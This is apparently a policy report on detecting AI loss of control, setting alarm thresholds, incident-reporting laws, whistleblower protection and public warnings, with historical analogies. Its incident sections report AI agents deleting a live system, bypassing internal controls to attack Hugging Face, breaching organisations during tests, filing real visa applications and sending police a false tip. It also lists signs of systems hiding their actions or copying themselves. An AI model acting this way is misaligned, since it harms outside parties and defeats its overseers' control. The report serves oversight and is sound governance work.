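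The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because the model runs on other people's computers. Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI have written a separate framework for such models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026).

Outsiders can look for traces that AI systems leave in public. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, weapons monitoring and human rights investigations, and identified 12 such traces. The table lists seven, with the paper's ratings of how feasible each is to monitor and how much it would reveal.

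| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users publish, showing an AI system being manipulative or disobedient | High | High |
| Doing far more than a task requires, or using very sophisticated methods for a trivial goal | High | High |
| Internet traffic to the companies that run large models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is really doing | Medium | High |
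| Unexpected outside connections, or copies of a system on other computers | Low; high if regulators have access | High |
| Budgets, purchases and official filings that show an institution handing over more decisions to AI | High | Medium |
| Continuous activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low |

The last trace is weak because it is easy to disguise. One AI agent worked on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break, but a user could tell the next one to work only during office hours.

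Bollinger and colleagues prioritize published conversations, unexpected connections or copies, and explanations that hide a system's actions. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, already collects published conversations and has documented hundreds of incidents. These reports need checking because humans seem to have run or directed many of the accounts on one social network supposedly populated by AI agents, and companies can benefit from dramatic stories about how powerful their models are.

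### An international body to watch for loss of control

Bollinger and colleagues want a permanent international body to do this monitoring. It would be a federation, so that no single country controlled it, and independent of AI developers. Philanthropists could pay for it at first. It would rely mainly on public information and work with national AI safety institutes to get access to confidential data. It would warn governments, researchers and the public.

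Most safety testing happens before release, but many failures appear only when real users work with a system or it runs alongside old software. In December 2025, an Amazon Web Services coding agent given a routine request to fix a bug deleted the live system to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage. National institutes are poorly placed to watch for such events across borders, and they generally can't compel a company to share data.

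The proposal is weaker on access to data. Bollinger and colleagues write that none of their three priority methods needs the cooperation of developers or security agencies, yet they rate detecting unexpected connections or copies as barely feasible without regulatory access. The most revealing records, such as cloud companies' logs and bills, are private. The methods are also untested against a real loss of control, because nobody has confirmed one.

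Governments should still support a small version of this body. Collecting and checking published conversations requires no new powers, and an independent record of how deployed systems misbehave would be useful even if no catastrophe were coming. The body should not promise to detect an escaped AI system until the law gives it access to the necessary records. It would also need to decide how much evidence justifies a warning.

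### When an alarm is worth acting on

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for this decision. Suppose protection costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, and the probability of the harm is *p*. Doing nothing costs *pL* on average, while protecting costs *C* whatever happens. Protection is therefore worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*

In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson advise acting against a possible loss when its probability exceeds 0.1, if protection costs a tenth of the loss. Roulston and Smith (2004) apply this rule to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. Six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $60 in total, to save three sheep worth $600. The boy should therefore call them whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is more than 10%, even though as many as nine in ten of his alarms might be false.

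In this invented example, safeguards for an AI model cost $10 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion, so they are worth their cost if the probability of that loss is above 1%. One model in 1,000 is dangerous. A test detects 90% of the dangerous models but flags 5% of the safe ones.

Out of 100,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 safe models. The probability that a flagged model is dangerous is therefore 90 ÷ 5,085, or about 1.8%. The company should still act on the alarm, even though it is false more than 98% of the time, because 1.8% is above the 1% limit. Before the test, the probability was 0.1%, which was too low to justify the cost of the safeguards.

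A more expensive response needs stronger evidence. The company could get it by running a second test with the same error rates. If the two tests' errors are independent, a model that both tests flag has about a 24% chance of being dangerous.

| Response | Cost | Limit | After one flag (1.8%) | After two flags (24%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict staff access | $2 million | 0.2% | Yes | Yes |
| Add safeguards | $10 million | 1% | Yes | Yes |
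| Delay release for six months | $50 million | 5% | No | Yes |
| Abandon the model | $500 million | 50% | No | No |

The virus company should therefore take the less burdensome precautions now and wait for a confirmed result before taking the more burdensome ones. The second trial would need different participants and methods, since repeating the same design could repeat the same mistake.

Changing the assumptions can reverse the answer. If the $10 million safeguards would prevent only half the loss, the limit would double to 2%, and a single flag would no longer justify them. If the loss were $100 billion, the limit would fall to 0.01%. Even a model that passed the test would have a risk just above that, at about 1 in 9,500, so the company should add the safeguards to every model regardless of the test result.

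The answer also depends on whose losses count. Suppose the company would pay only $100 million of the $1 billion, with victims and taxpayers bearing the rest. Its own alarm level would be 10%, so it would ignore a 1.8% risk that society should want it to address. This is a strong reason not to let developers set their alarm levels alone.

### How early the alarm must sound

An alarm can be correct and still come too late. Suppose a capability doubles every *d* months and a response takes *T* months. The capability will double *T*/*d* times during the response, so it will grow by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*). For the response to be ready in time, the alarm must sound when the capability is at most

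2^(−*T*/*d*) × the dangerous level

If the response takes eight months and the capability doubles every four, the capability will double twice during the response, so the company must raise the alarm at a quarter of the dangerous level. If the danger begins when a model can solve eight-hour cyber challenges, the company should raise the alarm when it can solve two-hour ones. If the capability doubles every three months instead, the threshold is about 75 minutes, and if it doubles every seven months, a little over three and a half hours.

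The company must also allow for the time between tests. If it tests every four months, a model could pass the alarm level just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. Adding those four months to the eight-month response gives a total delay of 12 months, so with a four-month doubling time the alarm level falls to one hour. An alert threshold that allowed only for the gap between tests would be four hours, which would leave the company at most four of the eight months it needs to respond, and possibly none.

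This calculation assumes smooth progress, but developers release models one at a time, and some are much better than the last. If one model can solve 90-minute challenges and its successor can solve nine-hour ones, an alarm set at two hours will not go off until a model has already passed the dangerous level of eight hours. A company could allow for this by basing the alarm on the largest recent jump. If that jump was sixfold, an alarm set at a sixth of the dangerous level, or 80 minutes, would have gone off with the earlier model.

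Progress can also be uneven across skills. A model might improve steadily at most steps of making a virus while remaining useless at one essential step. Its average score would rise slowly, but the danger would jump when it mastered that step. Testers should therefore track the weakest essential skill as well as the average. They also need a measure that can keep doubling, such as task length, because a score of 60% cannot double.

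Models may also be more capable than they appear. If testers detect only half of a model's real ability, an alarm that should sound at a quarter of the dangerous level must be set at an eighth. Each such allowance makes the alarm sound earlier and probably makes false alarms more common. A company can avoid that trade-off by preparing its response in advance. If it designs its filters now and cuts its response time from eight months to four, it can wait to raise the alarm until the model reaches half the dangerous level.

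### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

The cost-loss rule assumes that people respond to every alarm, however many have been false. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, so they can be used to test this assumption. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, they killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share, a fairly typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

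Other evidence is less clear. Surveys of residents in the southeastern United States suggest that fears of a complacent public may be exaggerated. People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Someone who sees a tornado pass five miles away may think the warning was right, while a neighbour who sees only rain may not.

Roulston and Smith model how a forecaster should set a warning threshold if false alarms reduce compliance. In their model, people respond less often as the forecaster lowers the probability needed for a warning. Where protection costs 1% of the loss, the best threshold can rise from 1% to about 30%, which can cut average costs by more than half. These results hold when confident forecasts are fairly common and people are only somewhat intolerant of false alarms. If confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant, raising the threshold saves less than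 5%. AI catastrophes are likely to be closer to the second case.

According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, American forecasters' skill has not changed in recent years, but they now seem to use "a higher threshold for warning". They miss more tornadoes and give less notice, though Simmons sees merit in having fewer false alarms. That trade-off is harder to justify for AI, where one missed warning could lead to far more deaths than a tornado causes.

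Regulators and AI companies also differ from households deciding whether to shelter. A regulator employs people who can understand a 2% risk, and a law can require a company to restrict access after a flag even if its managers don't believe the alarm. Roulston and Smith recommend giving users probabilities and letting them decide, which should work better with a few trained officials than with millions of residents.

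In other ways, regulators may find false alarms harder to tolerate. If a regulator tested 40 frontier models a year with the invented error rates above, it would raise about two false alarms a year and one correct alarm about every 28 years. Most officials would never see a correct alarm in their careers. Each false alarm would cost a company money and give it an argument for weakening the test.

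A regulator would also struggle to show that its alarms were accurate. The US National Weather Service can score its warnings on lead time, missed events and false alarms, as Trainor et al. (2015) describe, because everyone soon knows whether a tornado came. If an AI company responds to an alarm by adding safeguards and nothing happens, the alarm may have been false or the safeguards may have worked. The regulator could instead publish how often a second, more thorough test confirmed the first. It should also announce the share of false alarms it expects before it raises any, so that people are less likely to take the first few as evidence that the system has failed.

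## Reporting dangers and near misses to authorities

Once a developer decides that an alarm is serious, it usually needs to tell someone outside the company. The developer may have found a dangerous capability, a near miss or a harmful incident. The virus company's trial result is evidence of a dangerous capability. It would be a near miss if a customer got past the filters and obtained a usable plan, but police arrested him for something unrelated before he ordered any materials. It would be a harmful incident if he made the virus and someone fell ill.

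Reporting a dangerous capability gives health agencies time to prepare. They would learn from a report of the near miss that the filters had failed, which is easy to overlook when nobody gets hurt. After an actual release, doctors need to know within hours what they are dealing with, but a full account of the causes can wait.

Definitions of "incident" and "near miss" vary, however. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both near misses and events that did harm as incidents. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on AI agents that exceed their limits during training and testing. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a "control incident" under this guidance happens when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even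 if this affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. If an agent leaves its test environment but does no damage, that is therefore an incident under the guidance, but only a near miss under a definition based on harm. A reporting law should describe the events it covers rather than rely on the word "incident".

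### Why aviation collects near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines' pilots.

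Near misses are useful because they are more common than accidents. Suppose a failure happens ten times a year across five AI companies, and 1 in 100 of these failures causes serious harm, or about one per decade. Each company would see the failure about twice a year and might dismiss it as a fluke. A shared system that received reports of only half the failures would still have five in the first year, when the chance of serious harm was about 10%. Near misses help predict disasters only if both have the same causes. A thousand reports of agents deleting the wrong file, for example, may reveal little about engineered viruses.

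People rarely report their own mistakes if they expect punishment. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports the following year. NASA removes names and other identifying details, and the FAA generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. NASA also sends out safety alerts and a monthly newsletter based on the reports, so pilots can see that their reports are read.

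*AI Incident Reporting* attributes the system's success to its confidential, voluntary and non-punitive approach, and notes the claim that the system drastically reduced the fatality rate in American aviation. That claim probably gives the system too much credit, because airlines also began installing alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground.

Anonymity and goodwill will do less to encourage reporting by AI developers than by pilots. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so removing a company's name from a report may not hide which company it was. Pilots also risk their own lives, while a developer may lose sales by reporting and bear little of the harm if it stays silent. Individual employees are more like pilots, so a confidential channel would suit them better than it would suit their employers.

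### How a report travels from finder to defender

Aviation's reporting system covers events that have already gone wrong. In June 2024, researchers who had interviewed 66 experts proposed a process for reporting dangerous capabilities before anyone uses them. They called it coordinated disclosure, after the cybersecurity practice of privately telling a software maker about a flaw so the company can fix it before the public finds out.

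The process has three roles. Finders discover the capability. They are usually the developer's own staff, but can also be hired evaluators, government testers or independent researchers. A coordinator, preferably inside the government, receives reports, judges how urgent they are and passes them on. Defenders can reduce the danger, and include government agencies, AI companies and others such as firms that make DNA to order. The researchers illustrated the process with a cyber example:

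1. Partway through training, a developer finds that its model has become much better at discovering and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator.
2. The coordinator passes the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the lead agency for such threats.
3. CISA checks the result, finds it alarming and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer improves security around the model.
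4. Federal agencies and the developer use the model to find flaws in infrastructure, and the operators fix them.
5. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

The process depends on attackers not knowing about the capability or having no access to a model that has it. If the developer had already published the weights, defenders would have almost no head start. The process also works better for software than for biology. A company can distribute a software fix in days, but the virus company's report might lead to better screening of DNA orders or a vaccine programme, which would take months or years. Developers therefore have a reason to report biological capabilities on weaker evidence.

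### What companies report and what their staff know

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report more than individual discoveries. Governments would receive details of current and planned training runs and of how people use the models. Test results, near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities and descriptions of safeguards would also go to independent experts and other developers. Only developers that contribute information would receive any, which would give each of them a reason to join.

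This reciprocity rule suits routine information but not urgent warnings. If the virus company discovered that a common type of filter failed, a rival that had never joined might be using the same filter, which would put its customers in danger. The coordinator should send urgent warnings to every developer that needs them, including those that haven't joined. Kolt and colleagues also acknowledge that some information is both relevant to safety and commercially sensitive. A training technique can be both a safeguard and a trade secret, so a company could use commercial sensitivity as an excuse to share less.

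A company may also report selectively, or not at all. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a fictional developer whose new system speeds up AI research tenfold. Some employees fear that managers will let it do dangerous research on its own. They could warn the government, but don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The paper recommends regular government interviews with developers' employees, a hotline staffed by people who understand AI emergencies, and inspectors based inside the companies, as in the nuclear industry.

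Interviews can reveal what a written report leaves out. The virus company might report that "experts reached no consensus", while an interviewer who asked each biologist separately could learn that the two who knew most about viruses were the most worried. But employees may say little if their managers can work out who complained. Interviewing everyone in certain jobs on a fixed schedule would help, because being interviewed would not attract suspicion.

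A government needs both company reports and employee interviews, because the reports supply test data that an individual employee may not have, and the interviews let the government check whether the reports are complete.

### American institutions since 2024

US policy and institutions have changed since these proposals were written. In 2024 an executive order required developers to give the government some of their safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The AI Safety Institute, which several of the proposals relied on, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Congress has never formally authorised the centre (FedScoop, *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national hub for incident reports, which would have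 given companies and whistleblowers an obvious place to send them.

In October 2026 the government began to build something similar. Hoefer reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process. In their guidance on control incidents, CISA, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) created separate channels for reporting to each agency. They also ask developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting a system.

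This is progress, but a White House demand is not a statute, and the guidance is voluntary. The guidance also deals with agents that exceed their limits, so it doesn't cover the virus result. Having several channels could leave a company unsure where to report, or let it choose the least demanding recipient. The government should receive every report in one place and let officials there decide which agency needs it.

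### The AI Incident Reporting Act

The U.S. Congress' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced on 25 June, would require some AI developers to report certain events to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that one has occurred. The requirement would apply to developers of models that the Secretary decides could pose significant risks to national security or public safety.

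The bill would require a developer to report a model that tries to evade oversight or resist shutdown, the theft of a model's weights, or a model's ability to materially help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Under some conditions, the developer would also have to report signs that a model could greatly speed up AI research. The virus company could argue that one small trial did not yet give it a reasonable belief that its model was dangerous. But the bill allows companies to file incomplete early reports and add to them later, so the company would have little reason to wait for a second trial.

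Moran's near-miss clause is narrower than aviation's. It applies only if serious harm was reasonably likely and the developer's safeguards played no part in preventing it. The arrested customer's case would count, because the police stopped him by chance. If the last of five filters had caught his request after the other four failed, the clause would not apply, although other developers would want to know about the four failures. A better clause would also cover cases in which only one safeguard remained.

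The bill's other deadline would give the Secretary 48 hours after receiving a report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm to inform congressional leaders and the chairs of certain committees. Developers would have to report such risks faster than usual, by a deadline the Secretary sets. Forty-eight hours is a sensible limit for telling Congress, but the agencies that can reduce the danger should be told first. The bill allows the Secretary to tell these agencies but does not require it.

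A competing bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would require incidents to be reported within 72 hours, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. It covers four types of incident, three of which need not involve any harm. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill would also replace state frontier safety laws. One of its sponsors hoped for a committee hearing in November.

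### Whistleblowers and Europe's qualified alerts

Moran's bill does not protect employees who report that their company has stayed silent. Most frontier AI rules protect whistleblowers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but New York's RAISE Act and the Seoul commitments do not.

California's SB 53 protects employees who tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside their company about company activities that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the Act protects only employees whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The biologists who ran the virus trial would probably qualify. A salesperson who saw the result and learned that managers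 planned to hide it might not, even though her report could be just as useful.

In Europe, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. If an employer punishes someone who reported a breach, the employer has to show that it had another reason. The AI Office also runs a channel for anonymous tips. But the directive protects reports of lawbreaking, so an employee who thinks a model is dangerous but cannot say which rule the company has broken is less certain to be protected.

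Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then use its investigative powers, but it doesn't have to.

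The panel's power to alert the AI Office is useful because it does not depend on the developer's honesty. If independent researchers repeated the virus trial with the public version of the model and got a clearer result, the panel could send an alert even if the company had reported nothing. The power is less useful before release, when outsiders know little about the model. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a company, but it cannot carry out inspections. Employees may therefore be the only independent source of warning about an unreleased model.

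### The incidents of 2026

Several AI incidents in 2026 show how long reports can take. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the July attack on Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes intrusions during tests that Anthropic had misconfigured. Hoefer recounts two more cases, which Anthropic disclosed in October. In one, a model meant to fill out a practice form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website. In the other, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

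| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When authorities learned of it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Unclear | 16 July, through Hugging Face |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July |
| A Claude model submits visa applications | May and August | By October | By October | October |
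| A Claude model sends police a false tip | July | Late September | Early October | October |

The public knew about the attack on Hugging Face four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers. In the Philadelphia case, the police complained of a roughly two-month delay, most of which passed before Anthropic noticed what its model had done.

No general federal law required reports of these events. CNA explains that the United States has no broad duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour that has not caused concrete harm. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face were all privately owned in July. Every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal information, so the hacked organisations may have had their own duties if such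 information was exposed. New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force, according to METR's *Frontier AI Regulations*.

That leaves California and the EU. The answers below are interpretations of the law, since no court or regulator is known to have ruled on these cases.

California law may have required a report of the Hugging Face incident. Nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the category for models that deceive their developer could apply. CNA reports that the agents bypassed internal controls, but that doesn't necessarily involve deception. The case for a required report is stronger under EU rules if the agents ran on a model already on the European market, because the EU's code of practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

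In the case of the three organisations, a report to California is harder to justify, because a model that attacks real systems when someone has set up its test wrongly has not necessarily deceived its developer. Whether European rules require a report again depends partly on which models were on the market, and one of the models involved was internal.

Anthropic told the government about the visa applications, although it was probably not required to. The State Department processed none of the applications and said that its systems were never compromised.

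The false tip probably would not have to be reported either. A false tip about a homicide could waste police time or lead officers to the wrong person, but this one led to no injury or catastrophic risk.

Anthropic's voluntary disclosures deserve credit, especially since the law probably didn't require most of them. But companies can choose when to make voluntary disclosures, and nobody knows how many similar cases remain private.

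Moran's seven-day deadline starts when the developer knows or reasonably believes that something has happened, so a shorter deadline would not have fixed the Philadelphia delay. Anthropic detected the false tip in late September and told the police in early October, so it might have met the deadline despite the two-month gap. A law should therefore also require developers to check their agents' records promptly, for example within a week of each test. Moran's bill requires the date of discovery but doesn't expressly require the date of the event. A regulator needs both dates to tell whether a company was slow to discover an event or slow to report it.

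### Overload, secrecy and liability

A broad reporting duty could make serious cases harder to spot. Companies that fear a fine for failing to report may report everything, and agencies may lack people who can judge what they receive. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that wider duties burden both companies and agencies, particularly if officials must review every report by hand.

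Handling near-miss reports takes less work than it may seem if officials sort them first and study only a few closely. Suppose an agency receives 2,000 reports a year, and an analyst spends 15 minutes on each and chooses 5% for a two-day review. The sorting takes 500 hours and the reviews another 1,600, slightly more than one full-time job in total. Ten times as many reports would need about a dozen people. An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* suggests mandatory reports for the gravest events and voluntary ones for near misses. That would reduce the work, but there are few developers and they can lose a lot by reporting, so reports of the most serious near misses should be mandatory too.

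Secrecy is a harder problem. A report that explains how a model could help make a virus would be useful to a terrorist, and a government database of such reports would attract foreign spies. Companies also worry about losing trade secrets. The coordinator can reduce these risks by first asking only for the type of danger, how serious it seems, who has access to the model and whom to call. Specialists with security clearance can then examine the details at the company, so the most dangerous information never enters the database. Moran's bill would also exempt reports from freedom-of-information requests. But the health department cannot prepare if it never learns about the virus result, so the coordinator needs clear authority to tell the agencies that would have to respond.

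Companies also fear what Wagner called the "penalty for knowledge". Hoefer points out that a candid report could show a plaintiff or prosecutor what engineers knew and when. Moran's bill would largely address this concern. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that submitted it, or obtain it through a lawsuit. Governments could not use the information to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself or to respond to a risk to national security or public safety.

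The ban on using reports in court is reasonable because victims could still sue using other evidence, such as the company's ordinary test records. But the restriction on regulators is too broad. Suppose three reports in a year showed that the virus company kept giving hundreds of employees access to untested models. The public safety exception might let a regulator order it to stop, but the company could argue in court that the bill forbids such an order. The bill should say plainly that a regulator may act on a danger it learns about from a report, but may not fine the company for reporting it.

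Protection should also depend on prompt and honest reporting. The FAA's waiver has a ten-day limit and does not cover deliberate violations. A company that hides a near miss for six months, or lies in its report, denies the authorities the timely, accurate information that the protection is meant to encourage. Moran's bill would allow a penalty of up to $2 million for each violation and treat each day of a continuing violation as a separate offence. A company that reported 30 days late could face up to $60 million in penalties, which is enough to make a large developer take the deadline seriously.

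### What regulators do with the reports

Few governments collect reports of near misses. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for incident reporting and near-miss sharing. The measure combines the two, so the number that share near misses could be lower.

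Sidhu and colleagues found a similar divide in how organisations define an AI incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes near misses, while the EU AI Act and the OECD define incidents by actual harm. California's and New York's laws fall in between, because their deception category can apply before anyone is hurt. These differences make totals hard to compare, since a country that counts near misses will appear to have more incidents than one that doesn't, even if its AI systems are safer.

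Regulators can use reports to investigate a single event, tracing it back through the model's training, the tools it had and the decisions people made, or to compare many events and see which safeguards fail repeatedly and which usually work. An investigation needs detailed logs, while a comparison needs every company to describe events in the same terms. Sidhu and colleagues found no agreement on which purpose reports should serve, and the forms differ accordingly. Companies using the European Commission's template for serious incidents first report only what went wrong and the likely cause, and give firm conclusions later. Those using the OECD's template fill in more detailed categories from the start.

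A short initial report is better than a full one, because a company that must explain everything within days will either guess or delay. The EU's code of practice combines early notice with later detail. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and databases, and give users and other companies a way to report them.

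Those outside reports matter because automated monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. If the virus company's filters failed silently, a customer might notice before the company did.

Regulators should also tell those who file reports what happened to them. If the virus company reported a failed filter, the coordinator could reply that two other developers had seen the same failure and that one had found a fix, without naming either. That would give the company a practical reason to report the next failure.

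## Warning the public and other countries

A report that stays with a regulator can't help the hospitals, DNA suppliers and foreign governments that would have to deal with an engineered virus. They can learn of the danger through publication, warnings or notification. A developer publishes information by putting a document where anyone can find it. A warning is a message to particular people about a danger and what to do about it. Notification is an official message from one government to another, or to an international body that passes it on.

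Suppose the virus company releases its model with a system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards) and describes its trial on page 140. It has published the information and may have met its legal duty to do so. But to act on it, a manager at a DNA supplier would have to know that the card existed, find the page, understand the statistics and work out which orders to check. A warning would go to her directly and might read, "Until further notice, verify the identity of every new customer who orders a sequence on the attached list." Outside researchers can still use the system card to judge whether the warning was justified.

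The 1998 Aarhus Convention, a European treaty on environmental information, requires a public authority that learns of an imminent threat to health or the environment to immediately give the people at risk any information it holds that could help them protect themselves. The treaty covers threats from human activities, but it deals with environmental matters, so it is uncertain whether it applies to an AI model.

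### Reassurance before the L'Aquila earthquake

By March 2009, small earthquakes had been shaking L'Aquila, a medieval city in central Italy, for months. A laboratory technician named Giampaolo Giuliani claimed he could predict large earthquakes from radon gas, and a false alarm had frightened people in the nearby town of Sulmona. After a magnitude 4.1 tremor on 30 March, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, Guido Bertolaso, sent members of the department's scientific advisory commission to L'Aquila. In a recorded phone call, he described their meeting as more of a media exercise, meant to calm the public.

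The experts met for about an hour on 31 March. According to the minutes, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said that a repeat of the city's destructive 1703 earthquake was unlikely in the short term, but that nobody could rule it out. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, had given a television interview before the meeting. He said scientists had told him there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, and he agreed when the interviewer suggested that people should relax with a glass of wine.

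The science did not support him. A series of small tremors usually makes a large earthquake more likely, although the chance over the next few days is normally still low, perhaps 1% or less.

Many families in L'Aquila customarily went outdoors after a strong tremor. Two more tremors struck on the night of 5 April, and some people who would normally have left stayed inside because of what they had heard. The magnitude 6.3 earthquake at 3:32 a.m. killed more than 300 people, including the wife and daughter of Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon who was among those who had stayed inside.

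Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers with manslaughter. In October 2012 a court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had requested. Thousands of scientists had protested that Italy was prosecuting seismologists for failing to predict an earthquake. The judge, Marco Billi, wrote in his reasons that he had convicted them not for that but for assessing the risk superficially and giving the public incomplete and contradictory information.

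In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. It judged the experts by the science of the time and did not hold them responsible for his interview. It held De Bernardinis responsible for some of the deaths because his reassurance had led people to stay indoors. Italy's highest court upheld these decisions in November 2015.

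Nobody could have predicted the earthquake, but De Bernardinis was at fault for claiming more certainty than the evidence allowed, which led people to abandon a precaution they had been taking. Even without a prediction, he could have said that a large earthquake was unlikely but more likely than usual, and that anyone who felt safer sleeping outside should do so.

The virus company would make the same mistake if it announced that its experts had found the model safe, because its trial was too small to show that and its biologists disagreed. "We have found no proof of danger" would be true but misleading if the company left out the worrying result. The Italian appeal court set a reasonable standard for criminal punishment, but a duty to warn should require more of experts. If an official misstates experts' findings in public, the experts should correct the official publicly, and their contracts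 should allow it.

### From a minefield to Chernobyl

In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships, although the court did not find that Albania had laid the mines. A government can therefore owe a warning about a danger it did not create. Notice later became part of the broader duty to prevent harm across borders, which left open how quickly a state had to give notice and to whom.

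The Chernobyl disaster led states to write more specific rules. A reactor at the Soviet power station exploded early on 26 April 1986. The authorities evacuated the neighbouring city of Pripyat the next afternoon, but told no other country. On 28 April, workers' contaminated shoes set off radiation alarms at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening, nearly three days after the explosion.

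States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and matter for another country's radiological safety. The state involved must notify countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then send further information as it becomes available. Each state must also have a contact point available at all hours.

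Compliance is difficult to judge because few accidents have clearly met the trigger. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility and no state gave notice under the Convention. The amounts that reached the rest of Europe were too small to endanger health, so the Convention may not have required notice. One weakness of the trigger is that the state where the accident happens is the first to judge whether it matters to other states. Notice of accidents involving nuclear weapons is voluntary.

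### Why governments hide outbreaks

The International Health Regulations bind almost every country, but until 2007 they required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. They therefore did not oblige China to report SARS, a new disease that appeared in the south of the country in late 2002 and killed nearly 800 people worldwide. The World Health Organization (WHO) received an official report in February 2003.

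The current Regulations ask four questions about an outbreak or similar event:

- Is its effect on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. It must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox. A state has up to 48 hours to assess an urgent report once it reaches the national level, so it can take three days from that point to notify WHO and still comply. Local officials may have delayed the report before it got there.

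The rules apply regardless of an outbreak's origin, so a country would have to report an unusual illness even if it suspected that someone had used an AI model to make the virus. The rules probably would not require a country to report the virus company's trial, because nobody is ill.

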